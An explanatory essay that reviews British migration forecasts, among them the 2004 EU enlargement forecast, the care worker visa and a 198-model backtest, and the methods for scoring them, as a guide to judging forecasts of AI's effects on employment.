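# The track record of migration forecasting as a guide to forecasting AI's social disruptions

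## How migration and job forecasts are made and judged

Migration forecasting estimates how many people will move into, out of or within a country over a given period. According to *Migration forecasting* (2016), a briefing from the International Organization for Migration (IOM), its modern form dates from around 1970, when Andrei Rogers, whose work spanned geography and demography, began to put migration into mathematical models of population. Governments want forecasts because new arrivals need housing and school places, and asylum claims need processing. *Current state of play*, a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) of practice in its mostly rich member countries, found that at least 13 regularly forecast asylum applications. Eight forecast labour migration every year, and only four forecast family migration.

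Forecasting how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect employment is newer than forecasting migration. Students, career counsellors and state agencies in the United States already plan with the ten-year job figures that the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a federal agency, publishes in *Employment Projections* (2026). In August 2026 the Bureau began publishing ratings of each occupation's exposure to AI alongside these figures.

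Migration and AI's effects on jobs seem alike in several ways. Both depend on people's decisions. People facing a war, a wage gap or a drought decide whether to leave and where to go, and employers decide whether to buy a new AI model, which tasks to give it and whom to stop hiring. Governments can change what forecasters are trying to predict, as the OECD warns about migration. Both subjects are hard to measure, since no register records why a vacancy never appeared and few record why a person moved. Both also produce headline figures in the tens of millions. These similarities suggest that the record of migration forecasting may be a guide to AI forecasts, but only the cases can test that. There are also differences. Migration forecasters can check their work against decades of outcomes, while AI forecasters have only a few years, and the technology keeps changing while people adapt to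 it.

### Forecasts, projections, scenarios and conditional forecasts

People use these words loosely, which makes it hard to say afterwards who was wrong.

A forecast is a statement of what someone expects to happen, specific enough to score once the date it refers to has passed. IOM's briefing includes a forecast for Germany that gives ranges for immigration and emigration in each year from 2015 to 2020, with probabilities attached. For jobs, the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official fiscal forecaster, publishes expected unemployment rates. In *Assessing time series models for forecasting international migration*, Bijak, Disney and colleagues used these rates as inputs to a model of migration to the United Kingdom. The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it refers to. The OECD puts the longest useful horizon for migration forecasts at 12 to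 18 months.

A projection is a calculation of what follows if stated assumptions hold, and its publisher does not claim that they will. For Britain's official population projections, statisticians assume a figure for future migration and calculate the resulting population. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does the same for jobs. Its 2026 edition projects that American employment will grow from 170.3 million jobs in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035, and the bureau describes the figures in its technical note as "not intended to be a forecast of what the future will be".

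The Bureau's figure of 176.2 million assumes full employment in 2035. The Bureau first projects the labour force, then sets the number of jobs to match, less a small allowance for people between jobs. This method cannot produce a forecast of mass unemployment, whatever effect AI has, so the figure is not evidence that mass unemployment won't happen.

Readers tend to remember a projection's number and forget the assumptions behind it. According to *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, from the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science body, a projection becomes a forecast once someone calls it "most likely". A projection can still fairly be compared with the outcome, but a miss may mean only that an assumption failed, a possibility the publisher allowed for.

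A scenario is one of several described futures, usually without a probability, that planners use to think through what they would do. *Setting scenarios*, by Potančoková, de Valk and colleagues, describes scenarios for migration from the Middle East and North Africa to Europe by 2030. The researchers chose seven drivers, including political stability in the region of origin and policy in Europe, and let each either rise or fall, which gave 128 possible combinations. Each of 138 experts saw four of these scenarios and judged how far family, work, asylum and return migration would depart from the level of the 2010s. Their answers ranged from roughly no change to a doubling. The experts did not have to believe that any of the scenarios would happen, and a scenario is not a failure if it never does.

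The Bureau of Labor Statistics also describes scenarios for jobs. In one, technology advances at its historical pace. In another, AI speeds up that advance, and productivity rises more in some industries than in others. The Bureau quantifies only the first scenario because it has no data on how the productivity gains would be distributed across industries. It does not assign a probability to either scenario.

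A conditional forecast applies only if a named condition holds. In 2003 Christian Dustmann and colleagues forecast for the British Home Office how many people would migrate once the European Union had admitted new members. Their model left out the effect of free movement for citizens of the new member states. Bijak and colleagues report that it did fairly well for Germany, which kept its labour market restricted for a time, and badly for Britain. Scoring a conditional forecast therefore starts with checking whether the condition came true, and on what terms. The Bureau's technical note contains a similar conditional statement about jobs, that if AI raises productivity growth equally in every industry, output will be higher and employment the same. This is close to a projection because the Bureau assumes full employment in either case, whereas a true conditional forecast is a claim about how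 the world, and not just a model, will respond once the condition holds.

Exposure figures count the people or jobs that a hazard or technology could affect, but campaigners and journalists often turn them into forecasts. For a flood, the exposure figure is the number of people who live on the flood plain, not the number who will leave. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* that a high rating is neither a forecast of falling employment nor an estimate of how likely employers are to adopt AI, and a low rating does not mean that an occupation is safe.

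### Stocks, flows and net figures

Suppose a million foreign-born people live in a country on 1 January, and during the year 200,000 more arrive and 150,000 leave. The million is a stock, a count at one moment. The arrivals and departures are gross flows, counts over a period. Net migration is arrivals minus departures, here 50,000. If we ignore deaths, the stock at the end of the year is 1,050,000.

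A country with 500,000 arrivals and 450,000 departures has the same net migration, 50,000, as one with 200,000 arrivals and 150,000 departures, but it has to receive two and a half times as many people. In 2015, Germany recorded about 2 million arrivals and 860,000 departures, so its net migration was about 1.1 million. Potančoková and colleagues object to net migration because it is only the difference between two processes and doesn't correspond to a real one. It was still the most popular variable in the scenario studies they reviewed.

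Employment figures can mislead in the same way. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a gain of 5.9 million jobs between 2025 and 2035, which is a net change in a stock. That total includes a loss of 752,100 jobs in office and administrative support and a gain of over 2.2 million in private healthcare and social assistance. Job displacement, in which technology takes over the work and someone loses a job or the chance of being hired for one, is a gross flow. A forecaster who expects AI to displace five million workers and another who expects total employment to rise may therefore both be right.

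### Scoring

The simplest score is the percentage error:

percentage error = 100 × (forecast − outcome) / outcome

In 1958 the United Nations projected a world population of 6.28 billion for the year 2000. When the National Research Council's *The Accuracy of Past Projections* appeared in 2000, the estimate for that year was 6.06 billion, so the projection was 3.6 per cent too high.

Averaging forecast errors with their plus and minus signs gives the bias, the tendency to aim too high or too low. Averaging them without the signs gives the mean absolute percentage error, the typical size of a miss. A forecaster who is 30 per cent too high in one year and 30 per cent too low in the next has no bias but an average miss of 30 per cent. In the 1972 country projections for 2000, the National Research Council found a bias of 8 per cent and an average miss of 18 per cent. It also found that misses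 grow with the horizon, from under 5 per cent at five years to 17 per cent at thirty. Those are errors in total population, which changes slowly because most people alive today will still be alive in three decades. Migration can change faster because it has no such stable base.

Small percentage errors in forecasts of arrivals and departures can produce a large percentage error in net migration. In the earlier example of a country with 200,000 arrivals and 150,000 departures, a forecaster who had expected 210,000 and 140,000 would be off by 5 per cent and about 7 per cent, which most planners would accept. But the implied forecast of net migration would be 70,000 against an outcome of 50,000, an error of 40 per cent.

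A single number also doesn't show how sure the forecaster was. It is better to give a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. Calibration is how closely those stated probabilities match what happens. Over many forecasts, 80 per cent intervals should contain the outcome about 80 per cent of the time. The OECD's *How can the model be evaluated?* recommends checking this with a backtest, in which the analyst withholds the last few years of data from the model, runs it, and compares its output with the withheld data and with a simple benchmark, such as a constant forecast. If an elaborate model is less accurate than the constant forecast, its added complexity isn't justified.

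Take ten forecasts with 80 per cent intervals, and suppose that five of the intervals contain the outcome. Good calibration would put about eight inside, so the intervals look too narrow and the forecaster overconfident. How far can one lean on that? If every interval really had an 80 per cent chance of success, and the cases were independent, the probability of five hits or fewer would be

P(X ≤ 5) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(10−k), summed from k = 0 to 5, ≈ 0.033

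or about one in thirty. Bad luck on that scale is uncommon, but among thirty perfectly calibrated forecasters one would expect to find a record this poor. The size of the fault is much less certain. By the usual 95 per cent standard, five hits in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent. The record is decent evidence that something is wrong and weak evidence of how much. Fifty hits in a hundred would be another matter: the chance of doing so badly through luck alone is below one in a billion.

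Even the one-in-thirty figure assumes that forecast outcomes are independent, and in migration they often aren't. One war can push arrivals in ten European countries outside their forecast ranges in the same year, so those ten forecasts can't be counted as separate trials. A count of hits also doesn't measure how far the misses fell outside their intervals, or whether the intervals were useful. A range from zero to ten million would include almost any country's annual arrivals, but it would be too wide to plan with. Intervals that are too wide lead governments to pay for needless precautions, while intervals that are too narrow leave them unprepared, which Bijak and colleagues regard as potentially worse.

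Germany's arrivals and departures in 2015 both fell outside IOM's 95 per cent ranges. Either 2015 was rarer than a one-in-twenty year or the ranges were too narrow, and one year is not enough to determine which.

### Where the errors come from

Bijak and colleagues trace the uncertainty in migration forecasts to three sources. The first is unknowable future events, such as a war, a recession or a change of government. The second is faulty data. For years Britain's main source on migration was the International Passenger Survey, a sample of travellers that in 2016 included just over 3,000 people who declared an intention to migrate. It recorded how long they meant to stay, which could differ from how long they stayed. Its early focus on the largest airports and Channel crossings also caused problems after the European Union expanded eastwards in 2004. Such flaws in the data would have affected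 even a perfect model's forecasts. The third source is the choice of model. Different models applied to the same data give different forecasts and different degrees of confidence, which is why Bijak and colleagues ran 198 of them on British figures.

Better surveys and better theory can shrink the last two but do little to reduce the first, which dominates as the forecast horizon lengthens. Bijak's *From uncertainty to policy* therefore matches methods to horizons, with early warning models for the present, statistical forecasts for a few years ahead, and scenarios for decades ahead.

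A structural break damages forecasts more than a single bad year does, because it is a lasting change in how a process behaves, after which past data mislead. Free movement for new European Union citizens in 2004 was one example, and none of the models that Bijak and colleagues tested predicted migration well across such breaks. The argument about AI and jobs depends largely on whether AI is a structural break for employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* defends the assumption that the future will resemble the past, on the ground that it has generally held because employers and workers take time to fit new technology into their work. The agency also concedes that if technology advances much faster than before, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results". These statements are compatible, because the assumption's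 past success does not show that it would hold after a structural break.

Deep uncertainty is a more severe case, in which experts cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities of the outcomes. It differs from a wide interval, because someone who gives a range of 50,000 to 500,000 arrivals with 80 per cent confidence has still made a claim about probability that could be tested with enough repetitions. Under deep uncertainty, two competent forecasters may give ranges that do not overlap, and no available data can show which is right. Averaging the two would only hide the disagreement. Migration several decades ahead is deeply uncertain because, as Bijak notes, there is no single theory of human mobility and the drivers are themselves hard to forecast. AI's effect on jobs may be deeply uncertain at much shorter horizons.

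## British forecasts made before new migration routes opened

When a government opens a new migration route, forecasters have no data on how many people will use it, so they have to rely on evidence from elsewhere. Britain's best-known forecast of this kind was made before ten countries joined the European Union on 1 May 2004. Eight of them, which British officials call the A8, were former communist states in central and eastern Europe, and Poland was by far the largest. The existing members could restrict workers from these eight countries for up to seven years, but Britain let them in immediately.

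The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned a forecast from a team led by Christian Dustmann, an economist at University College London. In *The impact of EU enlargement on migration flows*, published in June 2003, the team predicted that net migration from the new EU members would average 5,000 to 13,000 people a year up to 2010. Far more people came, and British politicians have cited the forecast as a blunder ever since.

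### How the team reached 5,000 to 13,000

The Iron Curtain had kept most eastern Europeans at home, so the team had almost no record of their migration to Britain. Dustmann told the House of Lords Select Committee on Economic Affairs that the team therefore had to use past migration from other countries, and that estimates made this way "may get it very wrong" (*Minutes of Evidence*, 2007).

The statistician Mervyn Stone rebuilt the calculation soon after publication. In *Prediction of future migration flows to the UK and Germany*, he showed that anyone with a pocket calculator can repeat the last step. Stone was not neutral, since he belonged to the advisory council of Migration Watch UK, a group that campaigns for lower immigration (Migration Watch UK, 2003), but the arithmetic is easy to check.

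The team began with the International Passenger Survey for 1975 to 2000. The survey recorded too few migrants from any one country, so the team merged 35 countries and areas into nine regional groups. They then calculated 234 migration rates, one for each group in each of the 26 years, by dividing net migration to Britain by the population of the place of origin.

They then fitted a simple model to those rates:

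rate in a given year = overall average + regional difference + shock common to all regions + random disturbance

In this model, each region's rate has its own fixed level. A common shock can raise or lower the rates in every region, and part of it carries over into the next year, but the rates always drift back. The model has no trend, although Dustmann and colleagues noticed a slight upward one in part of the data, which Stone pointed out was inconsistent with their model. Britain's total net migration was also climbing. In a *Memorandum* to Parliament, the National Institute of Economic and Social Research put it at under 50,000 a year for most of the 1990s and over 150,000 a year between 1998 and 2003.

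The team also tried a version in which migration depended on income per head in the destination relative to the country of origin. For Germany, they kept this variable and built scenarios in which incomes in the new member states caught up quickly or slowly. In the British data, larger income gaps went with less migration, the opposite of what they expected, so they dropped the variable. The British figures therefore leave out the wage gap between Poland and Britain, which was the most obvious reason to expect Poles to come.

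The last step was to multiply the average of the 234 rates by the population of the joining countries, which was about 76 million. The average rate was 0.0000641, or about 64 net migrants a year for every million people in the place of origin.

low figure: 0.0000641 × 76 million ≈ 4,900, rounded to 5,000

high figure: (0.0000641 + 0.0001) × 76 million ≈ 12,500, published as 13,000

The 0.0001 in the second line is one standard deviation of the differences between regions, which measures how widely regional levels spread around their average. The team's unrounded figure was 12,568. The low figure therefore applies if eastern Europe is a typical region of origin, and the high figure applies if its level is one standard deviation above average. The range is not a prediction interval. If regional levels followed a bell curve, about one region in six would lie above the high figure. More importantly,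 the data did not show where eastern Europe belonged on that curve. Stone concluded that the forecast was a lay judgement that needed no econometrics.

It was also strange to apply this average to Poland. Dustmann and colleagues remarked that British rates were low because many migrants came from countries with huge populations, such as India, Pakistan and the United States. At 64 per million, a country of a billion people sends 64,000 net migrants a year, while Poland, with roughly 40 million, sends about 2,600. Stone thought this observation undermined the whole exercise, and it is hard to disagree, since the size of India's population has very little bearing on how many Poles want to work in Britain.

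### How large the error was

The House of Lords committee set out the early results in *Measuring and Predicting Immigration from Eastern Europe*, an appendix to its 2008 report on immigration. According to the Office for National Statistics (ONS), net migration from the A8 averaged 66,000 a year in 2005 and 2006, and gross arrivals averaged 84,000. But an average of 216,000 people a year signed up to the Worker Registration Scheme, which Britain had set up to record A8 citizens taking jobs.

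Later estimates of actual migration were both lower and higher than earlier ones. In *How Early Estimates for Migration Flows after EU Enlargement in 2004*, Dustmann and Preston (2014) cited an ONS total of 423,000 net migrants from 2004 to 2012, or 47,000 a year. But the 2011 census had counted more people in the country than the migration statistics implied. Migration Watch UK argued in *Full Fact On East European Migration Falls Well Short Of The Mark* that the true figure was about 100,000 a year.

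The table compares each measure with 13,000, the top of the forecast range.

| Measure of A8 migration | People a year | Multiple of 13,000 | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net, 2004–2012, before any census correction | 47,000 | 3.6 | −72% |
| Net, 2005–2006 | 66,000 | 5.1 | −80% |
| Gross long-term arrivals, 2005–2006 | 84,000 | 6.5 | −85% |
| Net, Migration Watch UK's census-based estimate | 100,000 | 7.7 | −87% |
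| Worker registrations, 2005–2006 | 216,000 | 16.6 | −94% |

Only the net figures measure what the team forecast. Registrations count arrivals without subtracting departures, and they include people who came for a summer, whereas the ONS counts only those who intend to stay at least a year. Registrations also omit the self-employed and anyone who didn't register. Dustmann gave the Lords an example of how much the two kinds of figure can differ. If 200,000 people arrive every year and each stays for two years, then after ten years the country has gained 400,000 people, an average of 40,000 a year.

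The percentage errors look closer together than the multiples because a forecast that is too low cannot miss by more than 100 per cent of the outcome. Politicians preferred to divide the error by the forecast, which gives a percentage with no upper limit. Dustmann and Preston collected some of these figures. Lord Howell, a Conservative, said in 2005 that the forecast was out by about 2,200 per cent, and the Liberal Democrat Chris Huhne put the error at 1,373 per cent in 2008. Some critics also compared an annual average with a total for several years.

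The forecast was for a ten-year average, and Dustmann told the Select Committee on Economic Affairs in 2007 that it would look much closer to reality by 2014, once many of the early arrivals had gone home. The average did fall, from 66,000 in the peak years to 47,000 over nine years, but it was still more than three times the top of the forecast range.

How much to add for the census is less certain. According to Migration Watch UK, an ONS review found that the statistics had missed about 350,000 net migrants over the decade, mostly eastern Europeans who came between 2004 and 2008. Adding 50,000 a year assumes that the whole shortfall came from the A8 countries and spreads it over seven years. This is a generous reading, but Migration Watch also cites a household survey in which Britain's A8 population grew by over 900,000 in ten years. In *Faulty figures or misinterpretation?*, Full Fact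 agreed that 50,000 was probably too low, but added that nobody could apply the ONS's revisions to the A8 countries separately. The top of the forecast range was probably too low by a factor of about four to eight.

### The rival guess of 40,000

Seven weeks after the Home Office published the study, Migration Watch UK called the study's upper figure "almost worthless" and offered its own figure of about 40,000 a year. Published estimates of migration from eastern Europe to the whole European Union ranged from 700,000 to 2.6 million over ten years. The group took 1.5 million as a rough midpoint, or 150,000 a year. Surveys suggested that 8 to 10 per cent of would-be Polish and Czech migrants preferred Britain. Migration Watch UK raised this share to 20 per cent because it expected Germany's labour market to be largely closed. That gave 30,000 a year, to which it added 30 per cent for family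 members.

Migration Watch UK's figure of 40,000 a year was closer to the outcome than 13,000 on every measure in the table. It was 15 per cent below the uncorrected nine-year average and 60 per cent below the group's later estimate of 100,000. Migration Watch UK did not say whether the 40,000 was gross or net. The figure was also falsely precise, because the same steps applied to the lowest and highest published estimates give about 18,000 and 68,000 a year, and the share of 20 per cent was a guess.

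Still, unlike the model, the guess started from estimates about eastern Europeans, however rough, and allowed for the possibility that Germany would stay closed. Its success suggests that in 2003 a few lines of arithmetic about the right people and the right policy were more useful than 234 data points about other people. One success doesn't show that forecasts from the group, which consistently argues that immigration is too high, are generally good.

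### Was the forecast wrong, or was its condition not met?

Dustmann's main defence is that critics have judged the forecast under conditions it did not assume. The team assumed that the other large member states, especially Germany, would open their labour markets at the same time as Britain. Only Ireland and Sweden did. Germany kept its restrictions for the full seven years, and people who might have gone there went to Britain or Ireland instead. On this view, the forecast depended on a condition that was not met, so nobody can strictly say whether it was right.

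The defence is partly convincing. Germany was nearer to the A8 countries than Britain was, and Dustmann told the Lords committee that if Germany had opened its labour market, "we would have seen lower inflows to the UK". The European Integration Consortium, a group of research institutes that later studied the enlargement, explained that most migration forecasts assume conditions in third countries do not affect how many people move between two others, and that this assumption fails when some countries open their labour markets and others do not. It therefore estimated migration to the 15 older members as a whole and declined to forecast it for single destinations such as Germany.

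If net migration was 47,000 a year, then for the original forecast to be right, at least 34,000 of those people, or 72 per cent, must have come to Britain only because Germany and other countries had shut them out. At 100,000 a year, the share is 87 per cent. Diversion on that scale is possible, but no one has shown that it happened.

Dustmann and Preston find some support for it in the study itself. The study forecast that Germany would receive 20,000 to 210,000 net migrants a year, and suggested that up to a third of them might come to Britain if Germany kept its restrictions. A third of that range is 7,000 to 70,000. Dustmann later gave Full Fact a single figure of 46,000, which he reached by adding 33,000, a third of average migration to Germany, to 13,000. This is close to the uncorrected outcome of about 50,000.

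Migration Watch UK correctly objected that the number 46,000 appears nowhere in the study. Dustmann and Preston had called the one-third share a "speculative observation rather than an estimate". The calculation also combines the high case for Britain with a middling case for Germany. The lowest and highest combinations give 12,000 and 83,000. That range is so wide that it would have been of little use to ministers, though even its upper end is below 100,000.

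The study's wording is a bigger problem for the defence. Its executive summary, which Stone quotes at length, raised the possibility that Germany would restrict free movement for longer than Britain, but said that even in the worst case, migration to Britain was "not likely to be overly large". Full Fact found a similar passage in the body of the study, which said that only a small fraction of those bound for Germany would come to Britain, because it was not a popular destination. A minister who read the study carefully in 2003 would have learned that the forecast depended on Germany, but also that it would not matter much if Germany stayed closed. Germany did stay closed, so the second claim was also a forecast whose condition was met.

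Bijak and colleagues judged that the team did fairly well for Germany. But the top of the German range, 210,000, was more than ten times the bottom, and the team described it as very likely an overestimate. The German figures also assumed open labour markets, and that assumption failed, as it had for Britain. If the failed assumption excuses the miss for Britain, it should also take away most of the credit for Germany.

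Accounts differ on how foreseeable the restrictions were. Dustmann told the Lords that other governments had retreated from their commitments in the last months before enlargement, and dated the study to November 2003. Ministers dated it to June, and by late July Migration Watch UK was already writing that the other major economies had decided to impose restrictions. Even if some governments were still undecided, the risk was public almost a year before enlargement. The Home Office had time to ask for a second forecast assuming Germany would restrict access, but according to Dustmann and Preston, nobody commissioned one.

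Ministers kept citing the research in Parliament. Hansard (2003), the parliamentary record, shows that the Home Office minister Beverley Hughes told an MP on 17 November that research estimated the numbers coming "will not be significant". Hansard (2004) records two more answers. In February, three months before the borders opened, Hughes repeated the assurance, and a week later she added that scientific experts had peer reviewed the study and that its findings were broadly in line with earlier research. She did not mention Germany, the borrowed data or the 5,000 to 13,000 range in any of the three answers. The only part of the plan that did not depend on the forecast was the option, mentioned in the November answer, to reintroduce restrictions if the effects were unexpectedly severe.

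The defence is only partly right. Germany's restrictions probably account for a good share of the error, and ministers dropped the caveats. But the team had already played down the most important caveat in its summary, and the figure of 13,000 would have had little evidence behind it even if labour markets across Europe had been open. A more sophisticated statistical model would probably not have made the forecast accurate, since none of the 198 that Bijak and colleagues later tested on British data handled such abrupt changes in migration well.

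### Romanians and Bulgarians before 2014

Romania and Bulgaria joined the European Union in 2007, and this time Britain kept restrictions on their workers until January 2014. Dustmann told the Lords committee in 2007 that the team would be on "much more robust ground" with these two countries, because researchers could now observe how Poles, Czechs and Hungarians had behaved and could more easily predict which other member states would open their labour markets. When a committee member asked whether the team had any such forecasts, Dustmann replied that nobody had commissioned them and that academic journals would not publish them.

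Forecasters had reason to doubt that Romanian and Bulgarian migration would follow the Polish pattern. Many Romanians and Bulgarians had already moved before they had free movement. The number living in the 15 older member states rose from about 700,000 in 2003 to almost 1.9 million in 2007. Those who had settled elsewhere might draw friends and relatives after them, or might move on to Britain once it opened, and forecasters could not tell which from the Polish data. The European Integration Consortium's objection also still applied. A forecast for Britain alone needed an estimate of how past restrictions had redirected people, and the consortium thought there was no historical precedent on which to base one.

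*From EU expansion to Brexit* (Portes, 2025) concludes that the two enlargements together led to large migration flows to Britain, with economic and political consequences. That counts against the expectation that Romanians and Bulgarians would stay at home. It does not show that any particular number was right, because almost any forecast in the tens of thousands could be described as predicting a large flow.

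### The care worker visa

Free movement ended after Britain left the European Union. In principle, this should have made forecasting easier, because the Home Office now wrote the rules on who could come to work, set the salary thresholds and issued the visas. Decisions made in Germany could no longer invalidate its assumptions.

In late 2021 care homes and home-care agencies were short of staff. On 15 December the Migration Advisory Committee, which advises the government, recommended making care workers eligible for work visas, according to its report *Adult social care and immigration* (2022). Ministers accepted the recommendation on 24 December, and the route opened on 15 February 2022. The Home Office did not produce an impact assessment first, according to *Immigration* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog.

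The Home Office forecast between 6,000 and 40,000 care worker applications a year. In *An inspection of the immigration system* (2024), David Neal, then the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, compared this forecast with the outcome and found that officials had decided 132,452 applications in the 12 months to October 2023. That is 3.3 times the top of the forecast range and 22 times the bottom.

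As in 2004, the size of the forecast error depends on the measure used. The House of Commons Library's *Statistics on small boat Channel crossings* reports 60,000 visas granted to care workers and 18,000 to senior care workers between June 2022 and June 2023. Workers in the wider health and care category brought an average of one family member each, so the total number of people may have exceeded 150,000. Neal's comparison is the fairest because it compares forecast applications with actual applications, though some applicants already lived in Britain.

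After the government dismissed Neal as borders inspector, the BBC's *Care worker migrant surge 'should have been obvious', says ex-borders inspector* reported his view that the surge "should have been obvious". He said this in hindsight, but the Home Office could have made a simple check against job vacancies. England's care sector had about 160,000 vacancies in 2022–23, four times the 40,000 applications that the Home Office expected at most in a year. Vacancies measure exposure and are not a forecast, since employers might have left many of them unfilled, but they would have shown that applications could go far above 40,000.

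The number of vacancies didn't limit migration either. An employer who wants to bring in a worker must hold a Home Office licence and give the worker a certificate of sponsorship. Neal's inspectors found that the department had granted 275 certificates in the name of a care home that knew nothing about them, and 1,234 to a company that had declared four employees. A certificate was valuable to someone who wanted to live in Britain, even if no job existed. A forecast based only on how many carers the country needed would have missed this demand.

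Because the forecast was low, the Home Office staffed the route for small numbers. The number of licensed employers grew from about 32,000 at the end of 2020 to almost 95,000 in November 2023, and the department had one compliance officer for every 1,600 employers. Some migrants arrived to find there was no work for them. Others stayed silent about bad treatment because losing their employer could mean losing their visa.

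The care route was part of a larger underestimate. The National Audit Office found that the Home Office had expected to issue 360,000 Skilled Worker visas, the main type of work visa, to people entering Britain in the first three years after it launched the route in December 2020. It issued 931,000. The Home Office made the forecast in 2020, before ministers opened the route to care workers, so here too a condition changed. But this time the Home Office changed the condition itself and could have updated its forecast.

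The department may also have underestimated the effect of tightening the rules in spring 2024. Officials estimated that the changes could reduce health and care visas by 385,000 over ten years, or 38,500 a year. Applications for Skilled Worker visas of all kinds fell by 252,700 in 2024 alone. The two figures do not cover the same visas, and tougher checks on employers contributed to the fall, so the comparison is only weak evidence of an underestimate.

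### The rise and fall of net migration since 2021

Work visas were one part of a much larger swing in British net migration. Net migration peaked in the year to March 2023, according to the ONS article *What is driving the current fall in net migration?* (Gregory, 2025). *Net migration to UK falls to lowest level since 1997* (Black, 2026) quotes a peak of 944,000 from the Guardian. Net migration then fell to 649,000 in the year to June 2024 and 204,000 in the year to June 2025.

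In November 2026, the ONS put net migration for the year to June 2026 at 77,000. ONS's *Long-term international migration, provisional* (2026) describes this as the lowest figure since 1997, excluding the pandemic. Net migration had fallen by 92 per cent in a little over three years, so a forecast that extended the 2021 to 2023 trend would have been far too high.

Gregory attributes the first, gradual part of the fall in net migration to rising emigration, especially among students who had arrived in large numbers after the pandemic. A forecaster could have predicted this, because a surge of people on temporary visas usually leads to a surge of departures a few years later. Policy changes also brought net migration down. Conservative ministers tightened the rules from early 2024, and in 2025 their Labour successors made care workers ineligible for new work visas. The Irish Times' *UK net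 migration falls to lowest level since 1997, excluding pandemic* (2026) credits both governments. The care route closed little more than three years after it opened, so a forecast for its tenth year would have been for a route that no longer existed.

In the year to June 2026 about 738,000 people arrived and 661,000 left, so net migration was about 77,000. That figure is partly a projection. The ONS used to rely on the passenger survey to count British citizens who moved abroad or came home. According to *Net migration continues to fall* (ONS, 2026), it now looks for people who start or stop appearing in tax, benefits and education records, and it has revised its figures back to June 2021 to match. The newest records were not available for the latest release, so statisticians projected the British figures forward by 15 months. They estimate that 137,000 more British citizens left than arrived.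 A 10 per cent error in that estimate would change total net migration by 18 per cent.

The ONS first estimated net migration for the year to June 2025 at 204,000. In May 2026 it raised the figure to 219,000 because, according to UnHerd (2026), it had overestimated how many people on family visas were leaving. In November it returned the figure to 204,000. A forecast of 215,000 would have been too high against the first and third figures but too low against the second.

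*UK net migration set to fall to lowest level since 1997* (Ferguson, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the Office for Budget Responsibility expected net migration of 120,000 for the calendar year, down from 171,000 in 2025. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) put net migration at 77,000 for the year to June 2026. Unless the ONS revises that figure, the forecast can be right only if net migration in the second half of 2026 is 43,000 higher than in the second half of 2025. The next test will come when the ONS publishes its next estimates, due on 27 May 2027.

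## A test of 198 migration forecasting models on British data

British forecasts missed badly before the 2004 enlargement and again with the care worker visa, but two misses cannot show whether a better method was available. The Migration Advisory Committee paid for a study that comes closer to answering that question. In *Evaluation of existing migration forecasting methods and models*, Disney, Wiśniowski and colleagues (2015) backtested 198 models on British data. Bijak and colleagues, largely the same team, published the results in a journal in 2019.

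### How the test worked

The researchers ran two sets of tests. In the first, the models used data up to 2003, the last year before the European Union expanded, and forecast 2004 to 2013. In the second, they used data up to 2008, when the financial crisis began, and forecast 2009 to 2013. Both dates made the test hard because migration was about to change. In 2003 forecasters could safely assume that more people would come from the EU, though not how many more, while in 2008 they could not be sure whether migration would rise or fall.

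Most of the data came from the International Passenger Survey, which starts in 1975. The team forecast arrivals and departures separately for British citizens, other EU citizens, people from outside the EU, and all groups combined, which made eight long series. Asylum claims made a ninth. Two shorter series, with only about a dozen annual figures each, covered new National Insurance numbers issued to foreigners and foreign students at universities.

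Each of the 198 models is a combination of a method, a data series and a cut-off date. Fitting five equations in two statistical traditions to nine series at two cut-off dates gives 180 models. The other 18 are models that use unemployment, models built on past official errors and a few models for the short series. In total, there are about 15 distinct methods. The tests are far from independent because one recession or treaty affects several series at once.

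The researchers scored each forecast by comparing its median, the value the outcome was equally likely to be above or below, with the actual figure for each year. They calculated the average percentage error, or bias, and counted how many outcomes fell inside the 50 and 80 per cent prediction intervals. A model received no penalty points for an average error within 15 per cent and five for an error above 50 per cent. The researchers penalised poor calibration on a similar scale.

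Under this scoring, errors in opposite directions cancel, so one forecast of non-EU arrivals from 2003 had an average error of only 1 per cent, although it missed by about 24,000 people in a typical year. The scoring also penalises intervals that were too wide as heavily as intervals that were too narrow, even though the researchers thought narrow ones more dangerous. For example, one forecast of total arrivals from 2008 was 1 per cent out on average, and all five outcomes fell inside both of its intervals, yet it received five points, the same as a forecast that was more than 50 per cent out but had well-calibrated intervals. The counts also rest on less evidence than they seem to, because a forecast that starts at the wrong level may miss ten years in a row for that single reason.

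### Autoregressive models and random walks

The two simplest models in the test make opposite assumptions about what happens after a shock. Both use the same equation:

ln(m_t) = c + φ ln(m_{t−1}) + ε_t

Here m_t is the number of migrants in year t, c is a constant, φ (phi) sets how much of last year's level carries over, and ε_t is a random disturbance. Because the model uses the natural logarithm, ln, it works in proportions and can never forecast a negative number of people.

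When φ lies between −1 and 1, this is a first-order autoregressive model, or AR(1). Migration then returns to a normal level, whose logarithm is c/(1 − φ). Statisticians call such a series stationary. Suppose the normal level is 100,000, φ is 0.6, and some event lifts arrivals to 150,000. The median forecast is then about 128,000 for the following year and 103,000 for the fifth year.

When φ equals 1, there is no normal level and the model is a random walk. If arrivals rise to 150,000, the forecast for every later year is 150,000, unless c, called the drift in this case, adds steady growth or decline.

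The two models also differ in how quickly uncertainty grows. Suppose that arrivals stand at 100,000, that the median forecast stays there, and that the disturbance has a standard deviation of 0.15, or roughly 15 per cent in a typical year. After h years, the standard deviation of the forecast's logarithm is:

AR(1): 0.15 × √[(1 − φ^(2h)) / (1 − φ²)]

random walk without drift: 0.15 × √h

An 80 per cent interval extends 1.28 standard deviations to each side. For ten years ahead and φ = 0.6, the AR(1) formula gives a standard deviation of 0.1875, so the interval runs from 100,000 × e^(−0.24) to 100,000 × e^(0.24).

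| Years ahead | 80% interval, AR(1) with φ = 0.6 | 80% interval, random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83,000 to 121,000 | 83,000 to 121,000 |
| 5 | 79,000 to 127,000 | 65,000 to 154,000 |
| 10 | 79,000 to 127,000 | 54,000 to 184,000 |

The random walk and AR(1) models give matching intervals one year ahead. By the tenth year, the random walk's interval is more than two and a half times as wide as the AR(1) interval, which has hardly changed since the fifth year.

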